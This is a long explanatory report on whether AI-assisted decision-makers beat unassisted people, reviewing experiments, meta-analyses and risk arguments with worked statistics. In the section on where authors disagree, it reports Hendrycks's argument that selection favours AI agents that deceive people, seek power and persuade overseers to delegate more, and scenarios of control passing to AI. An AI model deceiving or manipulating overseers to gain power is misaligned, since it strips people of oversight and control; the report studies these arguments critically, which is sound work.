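# Does AI-assisted decision-making outcompete unassisted human decision-makers?

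## What is being compared, and what counts as winning

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system gives advice and a person or organisation makes the final choice. The advice may be a chess move, a plan of attack, a price or the probability that a candidate wins an election. Some writers on AI risk argue that leaders, commanders and firms who take such advice will beat those who do not, so competition will force everyone to rely on AI whether or not they trust it. This argument holds only if AI advice gives a large advantage across many fields, because people can refuse the advice without losing much if the advantage is small or limited to a few fields.

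### Three contestants

The claim that AI assistance wins is incomplete without a stated opponent. An unassisted human decides without AI advice. An AI-assisted human receives AI advice and makes the final decision. AI alone is a system whose decisions take effect without a person choosing among them. The AI-assisted human can beat the unassisted human and still lose to AI alone, even in the same game.

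In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. CICERO, a program from Meta, plays the game and negotiates in English. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned it into an adviser in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*. Over twelve games with forty-one human players, they randomly assigned each player, each turn, to see suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither. Players with both kinds of advice gained the most territory, and players with none did slightly worse than the rest (a regression coefficient of about −0.05 points per turn). With both kinds of advice, novices who barely knew the rules played at roughly the level of veterans. CICERO also competed as a player in the same games and won eight of the twelve.

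CICERO's eight wins overstate its advantage, because humans held only two to five of the seven seats in each game. If each of the forty-one players played one game and CICERO filled every other seat, it held 43 of the 84 seats and would have won about six games by chance. Random assignment therefore supports the gain from advice, but the evidence here that AI alone outperforms the advised players is only suggestive.

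The difference between an AI-assisted human and AI alone can also be small. A person who accepts every suggestion makes the same decisions as the AI, only more slowly. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes an absurd extreme, a "human versus AI" match in which one algorithm picks all the moves for both sides. The Diplomacy players relied on the AI far less. Novices accepted about a third of the suggested moves and veterans about one in sixteen.

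### Augmentation and synergy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes augmentation from synergy. Augmentation means that AI-assisted humans outperform unassisted humans. Synergy is a harder test because AI-assisted humans must also outperform AI alone.

They illustrate the difference with two tasks from one earlier experiment, which kept the interface, the pool of participants and the accuracy of the AI the same throughout:

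| Task | Unassisted human | AI alone | AI-assisted human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel review task, AI advice raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, which is augmentation. There was no synergy, because assisted people were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. In the bird task, assisted people were 9 points more accurate than unassisted people, who were already more accurate than the AI, so there was both augmentation and synergy.

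An experimenter who never measured AI alone would correctly report both tasks as successes for assistance. Someone running a review site, however, would conclude from the hotel row that the person should be taken out. When there is augmentation without synergy, the reasoning that favours a competitor taking the AI's advice also favours handing over the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation remains the useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

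### Better decisions and won contests

Accuracy measures how close each decision-maker comes to the right answer, whereas winning depends on how they compare with each other. Someone who makes better decisions with AI assistance can still lose to a rival who started further ahead or improved more.

A better decision can even help a rival. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Depending on the game, an AI model could recommend offers, criticise a player's own offers or trade on the player's behalf. When some players let the AI trade for them, the others gained 21.6% more surplus, because the AI offered everybody better deals. That is good for the group, but a player who cared only about finishing ahead of the other two would gain less than the totals suggest.

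Chess has a standard way of turning relative strength into expected results. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised a system in which each player carries a rating, and the gap d between two ratings predicts the expected score E of the higher-rated player, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 200, the term 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or about 0.76. With d = 800, the term is 10^(−2) = 0.01, and E is about 0.99. The formula can be rearranged as E/(1 − E) = 10^(d/400), so every 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a printed table, which also gives 0.76 for a gap of 200 but rounds the expected score to 1.0 for any gap above 735. An older edition of the FIDE handbook describes the formula as a close approximation to its tables.

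If a player rated 400 points below an opponent takes advice worth 200 rating points, the player's expected score rises from 0.09 to 0.24. That more than doubles the player's expected results, but the opponent still collects about three quarters of the game points. If the opponent then also takes advice worth 200 rating points, the player's expected score drops back to 0.09.

A difference in Elo ratings gives an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win. An expected score of 0.76 could therefore mean 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. Elo ratings are also comparable only within the pool of players whose games produced them, so the rating of a program that has played only other programs cannot be compared with that of a person who has played only people.

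### Systematic and decisive advantage

How large an advantage must be to force competitors to act depends on how often they compete. An advantage is systematic if it recurs across many contests of the same kind, however small it is in each, and decisive if it is so large that the other side rarely wins.

Take a side that wins 55% of single contests, with no draws. In Elo terms that is a gap of about 35 points, which a spectator at one game would never notice. The chance of winning a best-of-101 series is the chance of at least 51 wins if all 101 games go ahead:

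P = Σ (k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101−k) ≈ 0.84

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k games the side wins. The same edge gives about 63% in a best-of-11 and about 99.9% in a best-of-1001. A trading firm that meets its rivals thousands of times a year can therefore turn a slight systematic advantage into something close to a decisive one. A government in a war, or a candidate in an election, may get a single draw, and at 55% they lose almost half the time.

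The arithmetic assumes that contests are independent, but with AI advice they may well not be, because an adviser with a blind spot has it in every contest. In the extreme case, a side might win every contest against 55% of its rivals and lose every contest against the rest. It would still win 55% of single contests overall, but a longer series against each rival would not raise that share.

Canaan and colleagues report that OpenAI let the public play its program for the team video game Dota 2 for four days in 2019. The program won 99.4% of its competitive games, but one human team beat it ten times in a row. If humans had an independent 0.6% chance of winning each game, such a streak would almost never happen, so the team had presumably found a weakness and kept using it. Even a very high average win rate therefore doesn't show how well a system will do against an opponent who has time to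 study it.

### What a fair test needs

A contest between assisted and unassisted people is informative about the risk argument when it meets four conditions:

- Both sides do the same task.
- Each side has a real opponent, one who reacts and is trying to win.
- The two sides have equal resources apart from the adviser.
- Neither side's own adviser scores the outcome.

Even giving a person and a machine the same task is harder than it sounds. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professional players in private matches. In those matches it could see the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides. The developers then made it move a camera around the map, much as a person must, and it lost a live match to one of the same professionals. One match is not enough to establish that the camera caused the loss, but the result makes the earlier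 wins harder to interpret.

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which a contest between a person and a machine can be unequal: what each side perceives, what actions it can take, its experience of the game, the knowledge others have compiled for it, its computing power, its exposure to fear and fatigue, and its common sense. They conclude that no such contest can be completely fair unless the machine is more or less a flesh-and-blood human. This problem is most serious when people are compared with AI working alone. When there is a person on each side, most of these differences are manageable, because random assignment can balance experience, nerves and common sense between the groups. The adviser's knowledge and computing power should stay unequal, because they are what is being tested. But the two sides should have equal budgets, so if one spends a million on an AI system, the other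 should have a million to spend on analysts.

The condition on scoring exists because an AI adviser tends to score its own advice highly. A chess engine will give high marks to a player who copied its moves, and a language model may do much the same for a business plan that a similar model drafted. Outcomes such as checkmate, sales and votes avoid this bias because they don't depend on the adviser's evaluation.

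Few studies meet all four conditions. Most evaluations of AI do not involve a human partner, as Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) complain in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*. They want more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, also object to the field's focus on superhuman performance by autonomous systems. Where researchers do compare a model with people, the human baseline is often the weak part of the study, and Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, call for much stricter practice.

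Experiments on people working with AI rarely measure how the AI performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers that compare assisted with unassisted people, and only 171, about 9%, included a measurement of AI alone. Experiments in which people face opponents are even rarer. According to Zhu and colleagues, virtually all the evidence on people using AI comes from individual tasks in which no one else's choices affect the result. Their own bargaining game has rivals, but everyone at a table had access to the same kind of help, so it did not pit people with AI against people without it.

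One large contest, the 72-hour hacking competition NeuroGrid in 2025, comes fairly close. It set the same 36 challenges to 958 active human-only teams and 120 active teams that used AI agents under human oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of the human-only teams. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high across all participants, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%. The organiser's brief, Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, adds that the best AI-augmented teams worked three to four times faster than their human-only counterparts, but that the strongest human team solved all 36 challenges while the strongest AI team solved 32.

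Everyone had the same task, and whether a team solved a challenge is fairly objective. The other conditions are less clearly met. Teams competed with each other on a leaderboard, but the puzzles did not adapt to what they did. Neither account mentions random assignment or matched budgets, so the teams that chose to bring AI agents may have been better prepared. Hack The Box sells cyber training to companies, and its conclusion that human expertise remains valuable serves its commercial interests.

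A human-only team finished first, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks, because there were eight times as many human-only teams. If the two groups had been equal in ability, a human-only team would have finished first about 89% of the time.

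## The argument that competition forces decision-makers to rely on AI

Several works on AI risk each make part of this argument. Put in order, it has six steps:

1. AI advice improves decisions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and the allocation of resources.
2. People can use the advice. This usually goes unstated, on the assumption that anyone with a good adviser will decide better.
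3. Better decisions win contests. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that people who refuse to let AI guide their decisions will fall behind competitors who allow it, and that a military without AI would be no match for one that has it.
4. Winners displace their rivals, or the rivals copy them. As Hendrycks tells it in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), companies and countries that resist AI lose out, those that go along with it expand their influence, and firms with weaker AI designs copy better ones.
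5. The edge grows as people check less. Hendrycks imagines overseers who check AI output carefully at first. After months or years with nothing to correct, their organisations drop the checks to save effort. Kulveit and colleagues likewise expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that don't.
6. Control passes to AI systems without anyone choosing it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a run of small, sensible-looking decisions that each save time or money. By the end, people have lost the skills they would need to take back control, and they cannot switch the systems off without destroying their own livelihoods.

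These are mostly predictions. Hendrycks calls his version a hypothetical story that is far from certain. His historical evidence is about AI developers, who moved from chess programs with rules that people could inspect, such as Deep Blue, to self-taught ones such as AlphaZero, which play better but are harder to understand. The developers did give up oversight for performance, but they were choosing how to build a program, which differs from a manager deciding to stop reading its advice.

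The comparison also changes partway through the argument. Augmentation, where AI-assisted people outperform unassisted people, is enough for competition to spread AI advice. But competition would remove human checks on that advice only if AI alone did at least as well as AI-assisted people, after allowing for the people's time and salaries. In the bird-identification task, AI alone did much worse than AI-assisted people.

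A firm might replace a person with an AI that makes slightly worse decisions if the AI costs less. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers must also follow minimum-wage and safety rules for human staff and pay social security contributions, and few equivalent requirements apply to AI. Once firms expect to automate a job, they have less reason to train people for it, so the AI's advantage can grow even if the AI doesn't improve.

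### Where the authors disagree

Hendrycks thinks selection also acts on the AI systems themselves. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that each generation resembles the last, and that some variants spread faster than others. He argues that AI agents will meet these conditions, and that the fastest-spreading ones will be willing to deceive people and seek power. These agents would then persuade their overseers to delegate even more.

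Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets have served people partly because they depended on people's work, taxes and cooperation. Once AI can replace these, that reason weakens, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

Hendrycks and colleagues also see competition as a reason to adopt AI. They warn that dependence on AI can erode human control, but they call successful adoption a determining factor in national strength and recommend carefully integrating AI into military command.

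In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) doubts that whoever adopts AI wins the competition. He distinguishes AI tools from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Companies and countries race towards AGI because each believes that intelligence brings power, but he argues that they would lose power to AGI rather than gain it. If he is right, the race is based partly on a mistake, and leaders who understood this would have a selfish reason to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues are less hopeful, because they think officials might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

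### How fast competition could spread AI use

How quickly winners displace their rivals depends on the size of their edge. Suppose that users of AI grow faster than non-users by a fixed ratio r in every period. If users hold a share p of the market, their odds are p/(1 − p), and these odds multiply by r each period. After n periods:

p_n / (1 − p_n) = r^n × p_0 / (1 − p_0)

The odds are 1/99 at a 1% share and 1 at a 50% share. Starting from a 1% share, users therefore reach half the market when r^n = 99, which gives n = ln 99 / ln r.

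| Growth edge per period | Periods from 1% to 50% | Periods from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | 924 |
| 5% | 94 | 188 |
| 50% | 11 | 23 |

This is a simple version of the replicator equation, a standard tool of evolutionary game theory. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose using such models to study mixed populations of people and AI.

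The length of a period matters as much as the edge. If traders move money to the better strategy every week, a 5% edge takes less than two years to spread from 1% to half the market. If customers reconsider their supplier once a year, the same spread takes 94 years. A party that can displace its rivals only at elections every four years would need 45 years even with a 50% edge. Small systematic advantages can therefore reshape a fast market, but through selection alone they would barely change politics in a human lifetime.

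Imitation shortens these times. If 2% of the remaining non-users also switch to AI in each period, AI users with a 5% growth edge reach half the market in about 21 periods instead of 94. With the same switching rate and no growth edge, they reach it in about 34. With imitation at this rate, most of the spread comes from copying, and people copy what they believe works. Rapid adoption of AI in an industry is therefore weak evidence that it gives anyone an advantage.

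Protected positions can limit the spread of AI use. If licensed monopolies or public bodies hold 30% of a field and never adopt AI, AI users can never take more than 70% of it. Regulation can slow adoption by requiring a person to do work that AI could do more cheaply. Slack, meaning spare money or goodwill, lets an organisation survive while making worse decisions than its rivals. If slack offsets four fifths of a 5% advantage, AI users have a 1% advantage left and take 462 periods to reach half the market.

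The argument's weakest assumption is that AI gives adopters a fixed advantage. The measured differences between adopters and non-adopters may exist partly because better-run firms adopt first. The last firms to adopt AI may be those it helps least, and an early adopter's lead over its closest rivals can disappear when they buy the same tools. However, market share can understate AI's influence. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few bots that behaved randomly helped a whole network of people coordinate better. They also warn that most models of such interactions treat artificial agents as independent, although systems owned by one company may act together.

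### How advice becomes delegation

A person can still sign off on every decision after losing most of their influence over what is decided. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies this distinction to companies that use AI for decision support. An AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off.

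Suppose a manager must choose one of forty suppliers, and an AI system recommends three. The manager makes the final choice, but the system has already ruled out thirty-seven, and the manager would have to repeat its work to find out whether one of them was better. Counting how often managers reject the system's first choice would not reveal this influence, because a manager who picks freely among three poor recommendations still looks independent. The system can also shape decisions before any options are listed, by sorting which cases deserve a manager's attention or by summarising documents the manager will never read.

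Legislatures could also come to rely on AI. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians who still formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Anyone who wanted to review that advice might need more AI to do it.

Some of the control that decision-makers lose may go to the company that supplies the AI rather than to the AI itself. Vendors train their models to favour certain values before selling access to them, and customers can change the prompt but not the training. Park gave models 20 business and other decisions with two options each, and compared versions of Meta's Llama from before and after this training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances justified it. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were at least comparably rigid.

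Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence of how often people hand over decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude during about a week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for people who outsourced decisions or actions that depend on their own values, such as what to say to a partner. Severe cases, in which someone outsourced many decisions across different areas of life, made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations.

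People who handed over decisions typically asked what to do or say, received a complete script, and accepted it with little or no change, and few pushed back. In 0.018% of conversations, someone appeared to have acted against their own values on the AI's guidance, for instance by sending a message they then regretted.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Signs of people ceding their beliefs, values or decisions to the AI became more common over that year. The researchers could not tell whether people had changed their behaviour or a different mix of people had started leaving ratings. Conversations in which people handed over value-laden decisions got more approval than average, but those with signs that people had acted against their values got less.

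The low rates of severe cases are only weak evidence against the competition argument. The study covered consumers, who mostly have no rivals, and it filtered out purely technical uses, so it would not have counted someone who let Claude make every design choice in a program. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they would have missed a person who gradually stopped checking over several months. Anthropic employs the two lead authors and made the models that classified the conversations, though the models' ratings were within one severity level of human raters' more than 95% of the time. The approval ratings do suggest that some people hand over decisions because they like to, without any competitor forcing them.

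### Human, cyborg and AI periods

Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete directly with autonomous AI. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Cyborg Periods*, divide this progression into stages, which different fields may reach at different times:

| Stage | Who performs best | Examples given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human period | People, later with a little help from AI | Research on AI alignment, high-level organisational decisions |
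| Cyborg period | Human-AI teams, ahead of both people and AI alone | Visual art, programming, trading |
| AI period | AI alone, with human-AI teams no better | Chess, Go, shogi |

The examples date from early 2023, and some fields may have changed since. Commenters disputed the chess entry even then. On leadership, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have also argued that AI's advantage shrinks for decisions with longer time horizons.

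In this report's terms, the cyborg period is the period of synergy. During it, competition favours taking AI advice and keeping the person. Competition favours removing the person only in the AI period, or earlier if the savings outweigh the worse decisions. Whether control passes to AI therefore depends largely on whether a field moves from the cyborg period to the AI period, and Kulveit and Hadshar say that some fields may never do so. They think global supply chains have been in a cyborg period for decades, and that other fields could pass through it quickly or skip it.

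A comment under the post suggests telling the stages apart by asking how best to split $1,000 between human labour and AI. All of it should go to people in the human period and all of it to AI in the AI period. In the cyborg period, both should get a share, even if the price of either changed tenfold.

Adding a person to an AI can make the team's decisions worse, even though the person can always accept the AI's answer, because the person may not know when to step in. If an AI is right in 999 cases out of 1,000, a person who corrects the one mistake but wrongly overrules ten good answers leaves the team with ten mistakes instead of one.

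### Agreements to hold back

Competitors could agree on limits. Hendrycks concedes that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competitive struggle and so stop selection. But Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary halt to AI development implausible, because militaries want the capabilities it would ban and, without a way to verify compliance, each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret. They favor deterrence instead, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

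Aguirre is more confident in agreements, because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. Governments could use that supply chain to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and to verify that developers comply. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AI tools would remain legal, so the use of AI advice could still spread.

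These proposals concern the development of powerful AI. An international agreement to limit reliance on AI advice would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count chips but cannot see whether a minister consulted a chatbot before a meeting. Rules within one country are more practical, because a government can impose the same requirement on every competing firm, such as having a person approve each loan. However, a loan officer could comply by approving every AI recommendation, so the rule would protect only formal authority. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that profit from replacing people with AI will use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

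### The price of careless delegation

Firms that stop checking AI's decisions can also lose to competitors. Hendrycks grants that developers have some economic incentives to make AI safer, but he thinks the desire for performance outweighs them. Whether a firm that uses AI gains by skipping checks depends on how often unchecked decisions fail and how much each failure costs.

Suppose a careless firm grows 5% faster per period than a careful rival, but has a 3% chance per period of a failure that destroys 90% of its business. Failures come once every 33 periods on average, and each one cancels about 47 periods of extra growth, so the careful firm wins in the long run. However, the careless firm has a slightly better than even chance of going 22 periods without a failure, by which time it would have almost tripled in size relative to its rival. If the rival goes bankrupt or copies it before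 then, any later failure comes too late for the rival to benefit from having been careful.

The penalty works best when failures are frequent and the firm that delegated bears the consequences. It also helps if outsiders can see which firms are careful, but Park notes that qualities such as prudence and safety margins are hard to measure or write into a contract, so customers and investors may be unable to tell a careful firm from a lucky one. If rivals all rely on the same adviser, they may also fail at the same time, and then none falls behind the others.

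## How a person and an AI adviser combine their judgements

The value of an AI's advice to a person depends on how accurate each is alone and on what the person does when they disagree. An AI that is right nine times out of ten usually gives no warning when it is wrong, so the person has to work out which advice to reject. The competition argument relies on the assumption that anyone with a good adviser will decide better, which can fail if the person rejects good advice or follows bad advice.

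### Four cases on a yes-or-no question

Suppose a person forms an opinion on a yes-or-no question, sees the AI's answer, and then decides. With only two possible answers, the person and the AI agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If the person keeps any answer that the AI confirms, the advice can change the decision only when they disagree.

Let f be the share of cases in which the person follows the AI when only the AI is right. Let s be the share in which the person holds firm when only the person is right. Then:

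accuracy = P(both right) + f × P(only AI right) + s × P(only person right)

Under-reliance means not following good advice, which happens at a rate of 1 − f, and over-reliance means following bad advice, which happens at a rate of 1 − s.

In a hypothetical case, an AI is 90% accurate, a person is 70% accurate, and their errors are independent. The person follows the AI in 80% of the cases where only the AI is right and in 60% of the cases where only the person is right.

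| Case | Share of questions | Person ends up right | Points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% | Always | 63.0 |
| Only the AI right | 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% | 80% of the time | 21.6 |
| Only the person right | 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% | 40% of the time | 2.8 |
| Both wrong | 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% | Never | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 87.4 |

The AI-assisted person scores 87.4%, which is 17.4 points better than the person alone and 2.6 points worse than the AI alone, so there is augmentation but no synergy. Someone who always picked the right side of a disagreement would score 97%. Of the 9.6-point gap, 5.4 points come from under-reliance on the AI and 4.2 from over-reliance.

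Suppose a person who is wrong 30% of the time keeps following 60% of the AI's bad advice when they disagree. The pair then beats the AI alone only if the person also follows more than about 90% of its good advice when they disagree (f > (0.90 − 0.63 − 0.028) / 0.27).

More generally, with a for the AI's accuracy and h for the person's, the pair beats the AI when:

(1 − f) / s < [h / (1 − h)] / [a / (1 − a)]

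The right-hand side is the person's odds of being right divided by the AI's odds, which in the example is 2.33 / 9, or about 0.26. If the AI improves to 99%, this ratio falls to about 0.024, and the person would have to follow more than 99% of the good advice for the pair to match the AI. With the original habits, the pair would score 93.3%, which is higher than before but now 5.7 points below the AI. Even a perfect choice between the two answers would add only 0.7 points to the AI's score. The same arithmetic applies to a chess player who consults an engine, and matching the AI becomes even harder if people lose their own skill by relying on advice.

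### Telling good advice from bad

Now suppose the person cannot tell good advice from bad at all, and follows the AI in the same share r of disagreements whether it is right or wrong. Then f = r and s = 1 − r, and the formula reduces to:

accuracy = h + r × (a − h)

If the person follows good and bad advice equally often, the pair's accuracy always falls between the person's and the AI's, even if their errors are correlated. Trusting the AI more moves the pair's accuracy closer to the AI's, but no level of trust produces synergy, where the pair beats both. Synergy requires the person to follow good advice more often than bad advice, and by a wide enough margin.

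The person in the worked example has some ability to tell good advice from bad, because they follow 80% of the good advice and 60% of the bad. Someone who followed the AI in the same overall share of disagreements, 76%, but chose them at random would score 85.2%. This ability therefore adds only 2.2 points.

In the hotel review task, people who followed the AI in 78% of disagreements, without any idea which of its answers were wrong, would have scored 69%, the same as the assisted people did. Other combinations of f and s give the same score, so the participants may have had some skill at judging the advice, but the result can be explained without it. In the bird task, assisted people beat both the unassisted people and the AI. Following the AI at random could not produce that result, so those participants must have had some idea of when to trust the AI.

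### Shared mistakes and informative confidence

It is generous to assume that the person's and the AI's errors are independent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and machines may rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions, in which case the AI's opinion adds little independent information. Suppose the AI and the person are both wrong on 6% of questions instead of 3%, with their individual accuracies unchanged. The person is then the only one who is right on 4% of questions instead of 7%. If the person follows good and bad advice as often as before, their accuracy with the AI's advice is now 86.8%, and the share of good advice they must follow to beat the AI rises from 90% to 93%. If the person is never right when the AI is wrong, synergy is impossible however well the person judges advice.

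Confidence can help a person choose between two answers if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% means the confidence is uninformative. This measure differs from calibration, which is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. An adviser that claims 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person decide which answers to reject.

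Li and Steyvers derive the accuracy of an ideal combination, which always takes whichever answer is more likely to be right given the confidence attached to it. Their formula can be applied to the 90% AI and a person who is equally sure of every answer:

| Person's accuracy | Sensitivity of the AI's confidence | Best combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 90.4% |
| 70% | 90% | 92.6% |
| 85% | 75% | 92.0% |

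When the person is much weaker than the AI and the AI's confidence is moderately informative, even perfect use of the advice gains less than half a point over the AI alone. The gain is worthwhile only if the person is closer to the AI's level or the AI is very good at flagging its own mistakes. A less accurate AI can therefore be the better adviser if its confidence is more informative.

Li and Steyvers tested the theory on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier and found a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and observed accuracy. Software combined the answers afterwards, and the people never saw any advice. The result therefore shows how accurate someone could be by weighing the two opinions ideally, which most people don't manage. They cite an earlier review in which only 16 of 53 studies found that people and AI together did better than either alone.

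### What the experiments found on average

The largest body of evidence comes from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pools 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, and their 2026 update, which covers only generative AI. Both report results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

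| AI-assisted people compared with | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted people | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of unassisted people and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. The two analyses share almost no studies, yet both find augmentation and no synergy on average.

Such gains can be roughly converted into chances of winning a contest. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that the higher score wins. A randomly chosen assisted person would then beat a randomly chosen unassisted person about 67% of the time with an effect size of 0.64, and about 65% of the time with 0.53. That advantage, roughly 105 to 125 Elo points, would be valuable to someone who competes often, but the unassisted person would still win about one contest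 in three.

The true gain over unassisted people may be smaller, because small experiments in both analyses tended to report larger gains, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. In the update, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. Their estimate of the loss against the better of the person or the AI alone comes from just 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers.

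It is unclear how much these results apply to competition. The 2024 meta-analysis covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI systems in it are older than today's chatbots. It did not record whether participants faced an opponent. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that all 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online settings. Typical tasks were classifying images and predicting house prices, where nobody is trying to make the participant fail. Few of the experiments, if any, can have been contests of the kind the risk argument describes.

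The pooled averages also give every error the same weight, so they would not show the benefit of a person who lowers average accuracy but prevents rare and very serious mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping such a person can be worthwhile, for example in radiology.

### Why it matters who is better alone

The results varied widely between experiments, and the best predictor of synergy in the 2024 meta-analysis was whether the person or the AI was better alone. The combination outperformed both when the person was better (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

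The AI was stronger than the person in 249 of the 370 comparisons, so the average loss (−0.23) partly reflects which tasks researchers chose. A sample with more tasks at which people excel could have given a positive average. For the competition argument, the split between tasks where people are stronger and tasks where AI is stronger is more informative than the average. This is because tasks move from the first group to the second as AI improves, which is the shift from a cyborg period to an AI period.

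Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, gives the same explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This is plausible, but the pattern could also arise if people judged advice equally well in both groups of tasks. For example, stubborn people might follow half of the good advice and reject 90% of the bad. If they are 90% accurate and the AI is 70% accurate, the pair scores 90.8% and beats both. If the accuracies are reversed, the same habits give 82.8%, well below the AI's 90%, because the people are now wrong more often when they reject advice. Researchers would need to report f and s separately to tell these explanations apart.

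The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose among set options or gave a number, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did slightly better (g = +0.19). The difference between these results is statistically significant, but the gain for creative tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts. Most strategic questions are closer to the decision tasks, though a commander or executive also has to come up with the options.

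In the 2024 data, the figure rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in 2023, which may reflect progress over time. The 2026 figure of −0.35 gives no sign that the trend continued. AI advisers have improved greatly since 2020, but people's ability to combine the AI's judgement with their own apparently has not improved as much.

### Consultants and doctors

Two early experiments with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, show how differently assistance can turn out for skilled professionals.

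*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a set of tasks within the model's competence, consultants with GPT-4 finished more work, worked faster and received higher marks for quality than those without it. The researchers also designed a business problem that the model tended to get wrong. On that problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

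In the formula's terms, the person is often right on the second task and the AI usually isn't. Advice lowers accuracy when over-reliance loses more cases than good advice gains. The frontier is "jagged" because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it, so the consultants could not easily tell which kind of task they were doing. Current models can do much that GPT-4 could not, so the particular business problem is now mainly of historical interest. But advice can still lower accuracy wherever people cannot tell which tasks are beyond the AI.

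The doctors' problem was closer to under-reliance. In a trial published in 2024, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using their usual reference sources, with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, each physician had an hour for up to six cases, and graders scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without. Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, gives the confidence interval for the difference as −4 to 8 points, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

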